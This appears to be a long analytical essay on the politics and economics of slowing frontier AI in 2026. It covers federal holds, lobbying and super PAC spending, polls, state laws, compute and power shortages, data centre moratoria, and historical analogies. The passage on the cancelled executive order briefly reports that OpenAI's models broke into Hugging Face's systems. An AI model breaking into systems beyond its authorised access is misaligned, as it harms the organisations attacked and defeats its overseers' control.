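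Counting days of delay also favours regulation as an explanation because a government hold has a start and an end. A developer that cannot raise enough money to train its next model may never set a release date to count from. Users would see only a longer gap between models, which a safety pause can also produce. OpenAI's accounts would help distinguish a funding shortage from a safety pause, since a company short of money would cut research spending, while OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came with extra spending on security and monitoring.

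## Votes, money and public opinion behind AI regulation

The US government held back frontier models for less than three weeks at a time in 2026, and Congress passed no law that would make longer holds easier to defend in court. Whether Congress will pass one depends on who would gain or lose from it and how much political power they have.

### Why regulation might fail, and why it might pass anyway

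Small groups with a lot at stake usually organise better than large groups whose members each have little. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost a developer $300 million. Spread over about 260 million American adults, that is little more than $1 each. The developer will hire lobbyists to avoid such a loss, but very few people will write to Congress over so small an amount.

Large companies may welcome regulation if it hurts their competitors more. According to Jones Walker's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, calling its safety advocacy a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, which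 is the opposite of what a company trying to burden smaller rivals would want.

Fear of foreign competitors can also make governments reluctant to regulate. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said of the United States and China that "there's only going to be one winner here" (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)).

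All three theories predict weak rules, or at least rules that the largest developers can accept. These predictions are most likely to fail after a serious accident, or when many voters become angry about the same thing. A politician may then lose more by siding with the industry than by regulating it.

*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, an essay from ChatGPT's early days, says regulation will come from professions threatened by AI. Lawyers, doctors and managers are a concentrated interest with close ties to legislators and civil servants. The essay predicts bans on AI in certain jobs, more occupational licensing and liability for developers. Such rules would directly reduce deployment, even if they did nothing about catastrophic risk.

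One reader replied that people whose jobs AI threatens will not unite against it, because it will benefit nearly everyone, including them. Another pointed out that a law to slow AI greatly would need the support of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts and the bureaucracy, and that the industry has to win over only one of them to block it. The essay's author answered that agencies can stretch their existing powers, as one did when it banned evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Commerce Department arguably did the same with its June export letter, but out of concern about hacking, not jobs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not protect any profession either.

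### Can one country restrain frontier AI?

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that no country can control frontier AI development on its own. Inspectors can detect a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Countries also have strong military and economic reasons to break any agreement, and those that comply fall behind. Because AI has so many uses, doctors, farmers and programmers would oppose lasting limits on it.

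The argument that AI development is hard to detect applies less to frontier models than to AI in general. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, but a frontier training run costs more than $1 billion, which few companies can afford. Using AI also doesn't seem to turn people against regulation. In a Pew survey cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), 62% of American adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, and 58% were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating it.

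AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could make American developers slow down today, with almost no preparation. China would slow down too, because its developers would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal, though how much is uncertain. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the United States could still lose its lead during a long pause.

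One of the project's proposals would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Anthropic used at most roughly a third of its computing power this way in the first half of 2026, so the rule would at least double the computing power available to its customers. Such a law could therefore delay a developer's next model while increasing deployment of its current one.

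Koonin accepts that a country can regulate how people use and deploy AI within its borders, so his argument does not rule out long holds on a model's release. It helps explain why a government might not want such holds, because its own developers would lose revenue while foreign competitors kept selling.

### The fight over state laws

Most of the industry wants one federal standard that would override state laws. The Senate rejected the most ambitious attempt on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the Republican Ted Cruz had proposed the moratorium and a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, led the amendment against it. An attempt to override state AI laws through that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal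 AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The industry's 99–1 loss in a Republican-controlled Senate is evidence against the idea that concentrated interests always win. But the senators only had to leave the states free to regulate, which was much easier than agreeing on a federal rule would have been.

Trump's December order tried to weaken state laws without Congress. It created a task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. This was apparently the department's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026)). Colorado replaced the law with a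 milder one in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit may have contributed, but efforts to amend the law were already under way.

The White House had a clearer success in Utah. In February it told a Republican leader in the state senate that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and, despite having opposed the White House, won with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

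Elsewhere, states kept legislating, enacting 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to a count by the trade group CCIA. In May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill even though CCIA had asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

### The cancelled order

In May 2026 the industry briefly seemed to have stopped even voluntary federal testing. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have asked developers to share new models with the government up to 90 days before release. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Sacks passed on Silicon Valley's objections by phone in the hours before the signing ceremony, and that Trump then cancelled the ceremony, saying the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 May the firm concluded that federal AI safety regulation was "on indefinite hold".

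Trump signed the order four days later. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, reports that the only major change was the cut of a 90-day period to 30 days, and quotes Dean Ball as calling it a fairly major win for the administration's safety wing. Industry pressure had changed the order but had not stopped it. The shorter period matters commercially because GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's leading model for only two or three months.

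The order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities, which fits the theory that a shock can overcome industry resistance. The government also responded after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, when the Federal Trade Commission sent both OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. So far, these shocks have led to executive action and investigations but no federal statute.

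### The employees' letter

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance methods that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow development later, although news reports often described the letter as a call for a slowdown. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Not all of the signatories agreed that a slowdown would work, either. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult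 and possibly harmful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

The letter explains why companies might want regulation without trying to capture it. Each fears losing its position if it slows down alone, so a rule that binds all of them could let each slow down as it would like to. The same rule might also protect the leaders from newcomers, and outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea and that Meta declined to comment.

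The government's main response was much weaker than the employees had requested. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

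### The House bill changes direction

In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that combined mandatory audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised the freeze, and that the leaders of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against preempting state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against the freeze.

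The sponsors moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act in July and limited preemption to three subjects: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan switched to floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

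Democrats will soon be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, so Trahan has less reason to compromise there. But preemption was what the industry stood to gain from the original bargain. Without it, companies have less reason to accept mandatory audits, and the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate may be harder to win.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) each reported record federal lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2026, a total of $5.79 million. A watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million, but the companies use different accounting methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million a quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the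 US* (2026)).

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic takes about 16 minutes to earn what it spent on lobbying that quarter. The totals don't show what the companies wanted. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, security tests for frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the industry is seeking government support as much as it is trying to prevent regulation.

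The companies and their investors spent far more on elections, where they backed opposing sides. The two main networks work through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give the money to candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national standard | Stricter rules, with states free to act |
| Main donors | Founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, which gave half |
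| Raised | $125m | $80m |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are independent of the networks.

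Leading the Future's higher success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The biggest upset was in South Carolina, where Republican senator Darline Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked group had spent $4.8 million on her.

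The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and an Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Other politicians may well have taken his defeat as a warning, even though his side spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

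The campaign against Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their employers have good reason to take such objections seriously.

Advocates of regulation also won House seats. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's. But neither network can count on the politicians it supports. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

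The results are even harder to interpret because many of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). A win after such advertising does not show that voters share the donors' views on AI. Both networks also largely withdrew after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

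Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have well-funded industry support, so the theory of a united industry facing a disorganised public no longer describes American AI politics well. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a pro-regulation group, was wrong when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, because Public First has spent money to support regulation.

### What voters want, and how much they care

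Americans consistently say they want more AI regulation, though support depends on the question:

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Should the government keep safety and data security rules for AI, even if that slows its development? | 80% yes |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 65% yes (77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans) |
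| CNBC, 2026, registered voters | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% pause, 32% continue |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI do society more harm than good? | About two-thirds more harm |

The Gallup wording reported by Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* is easy to agree with. It combines AI safety with data security, which hardly anyone opposes, and does not specify how much slower development would be. When CNBC asked about an actual pause, support was 28 percentage points lower, but a majority still favored it. The polls had different samples and dates, so the wording may not explain all of the gap.

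It is much less clear how many people vote on the issue. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, but the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. People are also more likely to say an issue matters when asked about it alone than when asked to choose between issues. A voter who objects to a local data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on frontier models.

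The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers some evidence that opposition to data centres affected votes. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But some respondents may have adopted the position of candidates they already liked. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Democrats would probably have gained seats without the AI issue.

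Politicians may still act on the election result, and their beliefs about it could matter more than its actual causes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money.

### What the new Congress and the states can do

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, they need the following Republican support:

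| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

A narrow bill on catastrophic risk could realistically win the votes of four Republican senators. After Trump signed the June order, even Cruz said Congress should now address such risks, provided it did not give ground to China. Eleven Republican senators are much less likely to vote against their own president. A frontier AI law before 2029 therefore probably needs Trump's signature, and he has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

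The same rules now also work against the industry. A federal law overriding stricter state laws would have to pass a Democratic House, so companies that want one are unlikely to get it in the next two years. If Congress is deadlocked, they will face a growing number of state standards without a federal one.

At a conference on 1 December, a Utah lawmaker, the head of an industry group and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In the outgoing Congress, 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee by September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

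Without the president's support, Democrats can still hold hearings, issue subpoenas and investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which could embarrass a developer into delaying a model. They can also attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills, which a president is more reluctant to veto. But they are divided over who should lead on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

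States can move faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. New laws could also come from Republican states, since Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. Most existing state laws require developers to publish and report information, but a state could go further, as New York's legislature did in 2025 when it voted to bar unreasonably dangerous models. It later repealed that provision.

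A ban in one state would probably reduce deployment only slightly, since a developer could block users there and keep selling elsewhere, as OpenAI did in Italy. A large state such as California would have more influence, because few developers would want to lose its customers. Developers might change a model nationwide to keep it on sale there.

### Politics in a slump

A fall in AI investment could make regulation less likely. Leicht argues that politicians lose interest when AI progress stalls, which seems plausible because slower progress would make warnings about uncontrollable models less urgent. Companies would also build fewer data centres, the most visible cause of voters' anger. And politicians would not want voters to blame their new rules for lost jobs.

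A slump could also make the industry easier to regulate, mainly because its warnings that rules would end a boom would no longer be convincing. It probably wouldn't run out of money for politics. Anthropic gave half of Public First's $80 million, and its contribution was about 0.03% of its cash and short-term investments, so even a developer in serious trouble could afford lobbyists.

The politics of AI regulation would change most if a developer or its lenders asked for public money. On 29 October, progressive House Democrats introduced a resolution against any bailout if the AI bubble bursts. No company is asking for a bailout now, but one that needed new money from Congress would have to pass the Democratic House, which could demand safety rules in return. Trump might then have to accept rules he would otherwise veto, and the developer would need the money too much to refuse them.

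## Limits from chips, power and local permits

A developer can have willing customers, plenty of money and no trouble with regulators, and still lack the computing power to serve everyone. Several of the largest AI companies said they were in this position in October 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also spoke of enormous demand and said the company was working hard to add capacity (La Gazette France, *La publicité ralentit chez Google, l'action dévisse*).

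Both companies sell computing capacity, so they have a reason to describe demand as strong. Better evidence is that Google, which used to serve its cloud customers from its own data centres, now also rents capacity from other companies. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet expects this to reduce its profit margins in the near term. Alphabet would have no reason to accept lower margins if it had idle machines.

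### Late capacity, costly memory and scarce power

Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter was $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because suppliers that rent out computing power by the chip delivered late, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). The delays also led Microsoft to trim its capex plan for 2026, and it now expects some of that capacity in the first half of 2027.

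It is not clear why Microsoft's suppliers were late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that electricity shortages and local opposition have held up several AI data centres, but does not link either problem to those suppliers. Neoclouds have also had to pay much more to borrow. Microsoft could therefore be short of capacity because a supplier lacked money or permits.

Memory chips are scarce too, and the shortage affects products well beyond AI. Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licences fell 22% in a year (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attributed the fall to the rising cost of memory and storage in personal computers. Sales of its Xbox consoles fell 14%, which The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes to higher prices caused by AI companies'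 demand for memory. Hood expects memory and storage costs to raise Microsoft's capex in early 2027. Part of the growth in AI spending therefore covers higher component prices and adds no capacity.

Microsoft seems to be in a hurry to fill the buildings it already has. According to udn, about 75% of its capex went on shorter-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Total capex grew by about 30% over that year, so spending on longer-lived assets, such as buildings, fell by roughly a third:

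1 − (1.30 × 0.25) ÷ 0.50 = 35%

Power may be harder to get than chips. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres due to open in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. It expected 30–50% of them to be late because of limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). If the late ones are of average size, they account for 5–8 gigawatts. By comparison, *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (MarketBeat, 2026) reports that Microsoft added about one gigawatt in the first quarter of the year.

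A gigawatt of capacity that opens a year late could cost a developer $50 billion in sales, as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue. That assumes it would earn $50 million per megawatt, which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks is the most Anthropic has earned. Most capacity earns far less, partly because developers use so much of it for research.

### Telling a shortage from weak demand

Prices and idle machines help to distinguish a shortage of supply from a lack of customers. In a shortage, customers queue and prices hold or rise. When demand is weak, prices fall and capacity sits idle. The evidence from 2026 is mixed:

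| Sign | In a shortage | With weak demand | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for chips | Holds or rises | Falls | Up 60% in a year for Nvidia's H100 |
| Price of using a model | Holds or rises | Falls | Down at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Use of capacity | Nearly full | Partly idle | New capacity at Microsoft fills almost at once |
| New cloud contracts | Customers queue to sign | Orders shrink | Down 12% at Microsoft |

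Chip rents are the clearest sign of a shortage. The H100 went on sale in 2022, but its rent has not fallen as rents for old chips normally do. Anthropic's costly short-notice rentals in the third quarter also suggest a shortage.

But chip rents measure what developers will pay, and developers are spending investors' money as well as customers', much of it on research. Chips could therefore stay scarce for some time even if AI users were paying too little to cover the cost.

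Falling model prices look like a sign of weak demand, but better technology can cause them too. Microsoft said in April that it had raised the amount of work its machines do for its most used Copilot models by 40%. With that improvement, a company could cut its prices by 29% and still earn as much from each chip:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.40 = 29%

A gain of that size would offset Anthropic's 20% cut to the price of Opus in September, but not OpenAI's fivefold cut in July, after which each chip would have to do five times as much work to earn the same revenue. OpenAI may have made other large savings, or it may have accepted less revenue per chip to keep customers.

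The evidence on how fully companies use their machines comes mostly from the companies themselves. In July Microsoft said customers were taking up new AI capacity almost immediately, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's $41B AI spending drives Azure growth and beats expectations* (2026), though this is a seller's description and not a measured rate. Google gave a more concrete figure, reporting that outside software was using its models at a rate of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, more than four times the rate a year earlier (IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026)). Demand is unlikely to be weak with use on that scale, though some of that use may depend on low prices.

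Microsoft's order book is the best evidence that weak demand, rather than short supply, is the constraint. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that the value of new commercial contracts fell 12% from a year earlier and the backlog stayed flat over the quarter at $677 billion. A supplier short of capacity may sign fewer contracts because it has little left to promise. A few enormous deals, such as OpenAI's, also make the value of new contracts volatile. Still, if new contracts kept falling after the late capacity arrived, weak demand would be the more likely explanation.

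Meta has both a shortage of computing power and weak returns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called computing power the biggest constraint on the worldwide launch of Muse, the company's personal agent, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by late October, but only about a quarter of them, or about 2.5 million people, used it on any given day.

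Muse is mostly free, so its popularity does not show that people would pay what it costs to run. Analysts at Bank of America expect it to use up capacity without bringing in revenue until at least the end of 2027. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports that Meta expects Muse to become ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it does, and each person uses it as much as now, the same spending could serve 25 million people a day, but Meta would still need a way to earn money from them.

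Computing power was probably the binding constraint for Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in the third quarter. It is much less clear that it was for OpenAI in the fourth. OpenAI opened its Dots agents to cheaper subscriptions while its revenue was flat, which a company with no spare chips would be very unlikely to do, because agents need a lot of computing power.

### Moratoria and refused permits

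More chips will not help without data centres that have the power to run them, and local governments have become much less willing to allow new data centres. In February the city council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a zoning change for a 200-megawatt project. Tulsa, Oklahoma, stopped all data-centre construction until the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* describes a Missouri town where voters removed half the council over a data centre.

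State legislators have also taken up the issue. They filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop new data centres above 20 megawatts until October 2027, but the governor vetoed it and the House did not override the veto. By October, state-level moratoria were holding up projects in Texas and New York.

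A local vote does not always stop construction. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but builders started work on it weeks later. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers elsewhere are contesting refusals and have begun to win. But opposition is growing quickly. According to Fortune, the number of active local groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. In an August poll, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from about half a year earlier.

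### What the cancellation figures count

Two organisations publish most estimates of the effects of this opposition. Data Center Watch counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed, while Heatmap Pro, a data service from the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156bn |
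| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130bn |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260bn |

The first two rows add up to $286 billion of US projects blocked or delayed between January 2025 and March 2026. With the second-quarter figure, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the total is $354 billion. These sums may count a project twice if opponents delayed it in one period and blocked it in another.

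The $286 billion includes projects that may open a few months late, and a company that fails to get a permit in one county can apply in another, so the figure does not measure lost investment. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to their data centres. The firm benefits if those risks look large, although that does not make its count wrong.

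Heatmap Pro's figures suggest that developers cancelled many of the projects Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that about $130 billion of the cancellations came in the third quarter, which leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year. Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the same six months. If both were tracking similar projects, developers had cancelled about two-thirds of them by value.

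Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. If the other 40% were as large and as likely to fail, the true figure would be about $430 billion. However, projects most often fail early, before the developer has bought equipment or perhaps even found a customer. Some of those data centres would never have been built anyway.

The cause of a cancellation is also hard to establish. Developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year, according to Heatmap, but measuring the effect of that opposition would require the cancellation rate for similar projects that met none. Borrowing costs rose sharply in the autumn, and a developer might well have dropped an opposed site because it could no longer raise the money.

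Early data centre cancellations were small, at about 4% of forecast electricity demand. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 with the 106 gigawatts that US data centres are forecast to need by 2035. Cancellations have grown since then, and roughly $1 trillion of planned investment now faces sustained opposition.

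### How to count a refused permit

A moratorium is legally binding, but it governs buildings rather than AI developers or their models, so it falls outside the definition of formal regulation used so far. Leaving it out of the comparison would make regulation look weaker than it is, while grouping it with rules on frontier models would mix two very different policies. It is best counted separately, as a legal limit on supply.

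When a government refuses a permit for a data centre, less capacity is available and chips in existing data centres become more expensive to rent. Developers then raise prices for users, tighten usage limits or earn less. Lower earnings would look like weak commercial returns in their accounts, although the government's decision caused them. Companies that already have powered sites could gain, because their capacity would be worth more.

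Permit refusals also take years to affect data centre capacity. A data centre that lost its permit in 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028, so this year's cancellations cannot explain this year's shortage. They matter much more to a forecast for 2031 than to one for 2027.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible size. Suppose that computing capacity would double in a year, from 100 units to 200, and that local opposition delays a tenth of the new capacity by 12 months. A tenth is what Sightline's lower estimate would imply if opposition caused a third of the delays. Capacity would then average about 5% less than it otherwise would during those 12 months, once the new sites were due. If deployment fell in proportion, the loss would be:

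5% × 365 days = about 18 days of deployment

That is nearly six times the 3.2 days estimated for the two federal holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The loss would be smaller if developers built elsewhere or moved chips from research to serving customers, and larger if more states adopted moratoria.

A permit refusal should count as a regulatory constraint only if the project would otherwise have gone ahead. If the developer had the money, chips and power connection, regulation caused the loss of capacity. If lenders had already withdrawn, the market caused it, whatever the council decided. A moratorium passed during a boom could therefore stop limiting construction in a slump, when few companies would want to build, and limit it again as soon as investment recovered.

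## Earlier technologies slowed by law or by weak returns

Governments and investors have both slowed new technologies, but the effects seem to differ. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, uses the term "useful bubble" for booms such as nineteenth-century railways and the dot-com boom, in which investors may lose money but society keeps the infrastructure (Mint, 2026). A legal ban leaves no cheap infrastructure behind and can last for decades. If that pattern is general, a lasting ban would limit AI deployment much more than an investment crash, which would hurt builders and lenders while people kept using AI.

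Six well-known cases offer a rough test:

| Case | Usual explanation | What fell | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Money | Share prices, by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | Passenger numbers roughly doubled from 1845 to 1850 |
| US telecoms after 2000 | Money | Capital spending, by about half in three years | Home broadband spread from about 3% of adults in 2000 to nearly half in 2007 |
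| US nuclear power | Law | Construction permits, from 23 in 1974 to none from 1980 to 2011 | Output more than tripled from 1980 to 2010 |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU | Law | Area planted in Spain, by about half from 2013 to 2025 | Farmers grow very little, but imports continue |
| Supersonic airliners | Both | Airlines' options on more than 70 Concordes, of which 14 entered service | Ended in 2003 |
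| Driverless taxis | Both | Several developers closed or lost their funding | Grew at the leading company |

### Railways and telecoms

British railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then crashed. Construction kept growing until 1847 because investors had bought their shares in instalments and still owed the companies money. Construction spending then fell more than two-thirds by the early 1850s. The network still grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850.

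The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko blames weak returns in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010). He argues that investors had reliable figures showing that demand for rail travel could not produce the revenue they expected. The main rival explanation is the financial crisis of 1847, which made credit scarce when railway companies needed it most. In either case, passengers got the use of lines that shareholders had overpaid for, but companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised.

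American telecoms companies also overestimated demand. In the late 1990s many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman found that it was roughly doubling every year. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002.

Some of the big phone companies blamed regulation, because a 1996 law made them lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. That may have discouraged investment in lines to homes. But European companies, which operated under different rules, also cut back sharply after overspending on mobile licences.

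Internet users benefited from the telecom crash because new owners could buy the cables cheaply. But in 2022, American spending on broadband networks was still below its 2000 peak, even before adjusting for inflation. A financial crash can therefore limit construction for as long as many laws do.

### Nuclear power: construction stopped but output grew

Companies stopped starting new reactor projects in the US, even though the government never banned nuclear power. Of the 259 reactors ever ordered, only 132 had received a full-power licence by 2011, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* reports that cancelled capacity exceeds operating capacity by the equivalent of 56 reactors like Vogtle 3, which opened in Georgia in 2023.

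Electricity output from nuclear power still rose from 251 terawatt-hours in 1980 to 807 in 2010. Capacity almost doubled, and reactors also ran for much more of the time:

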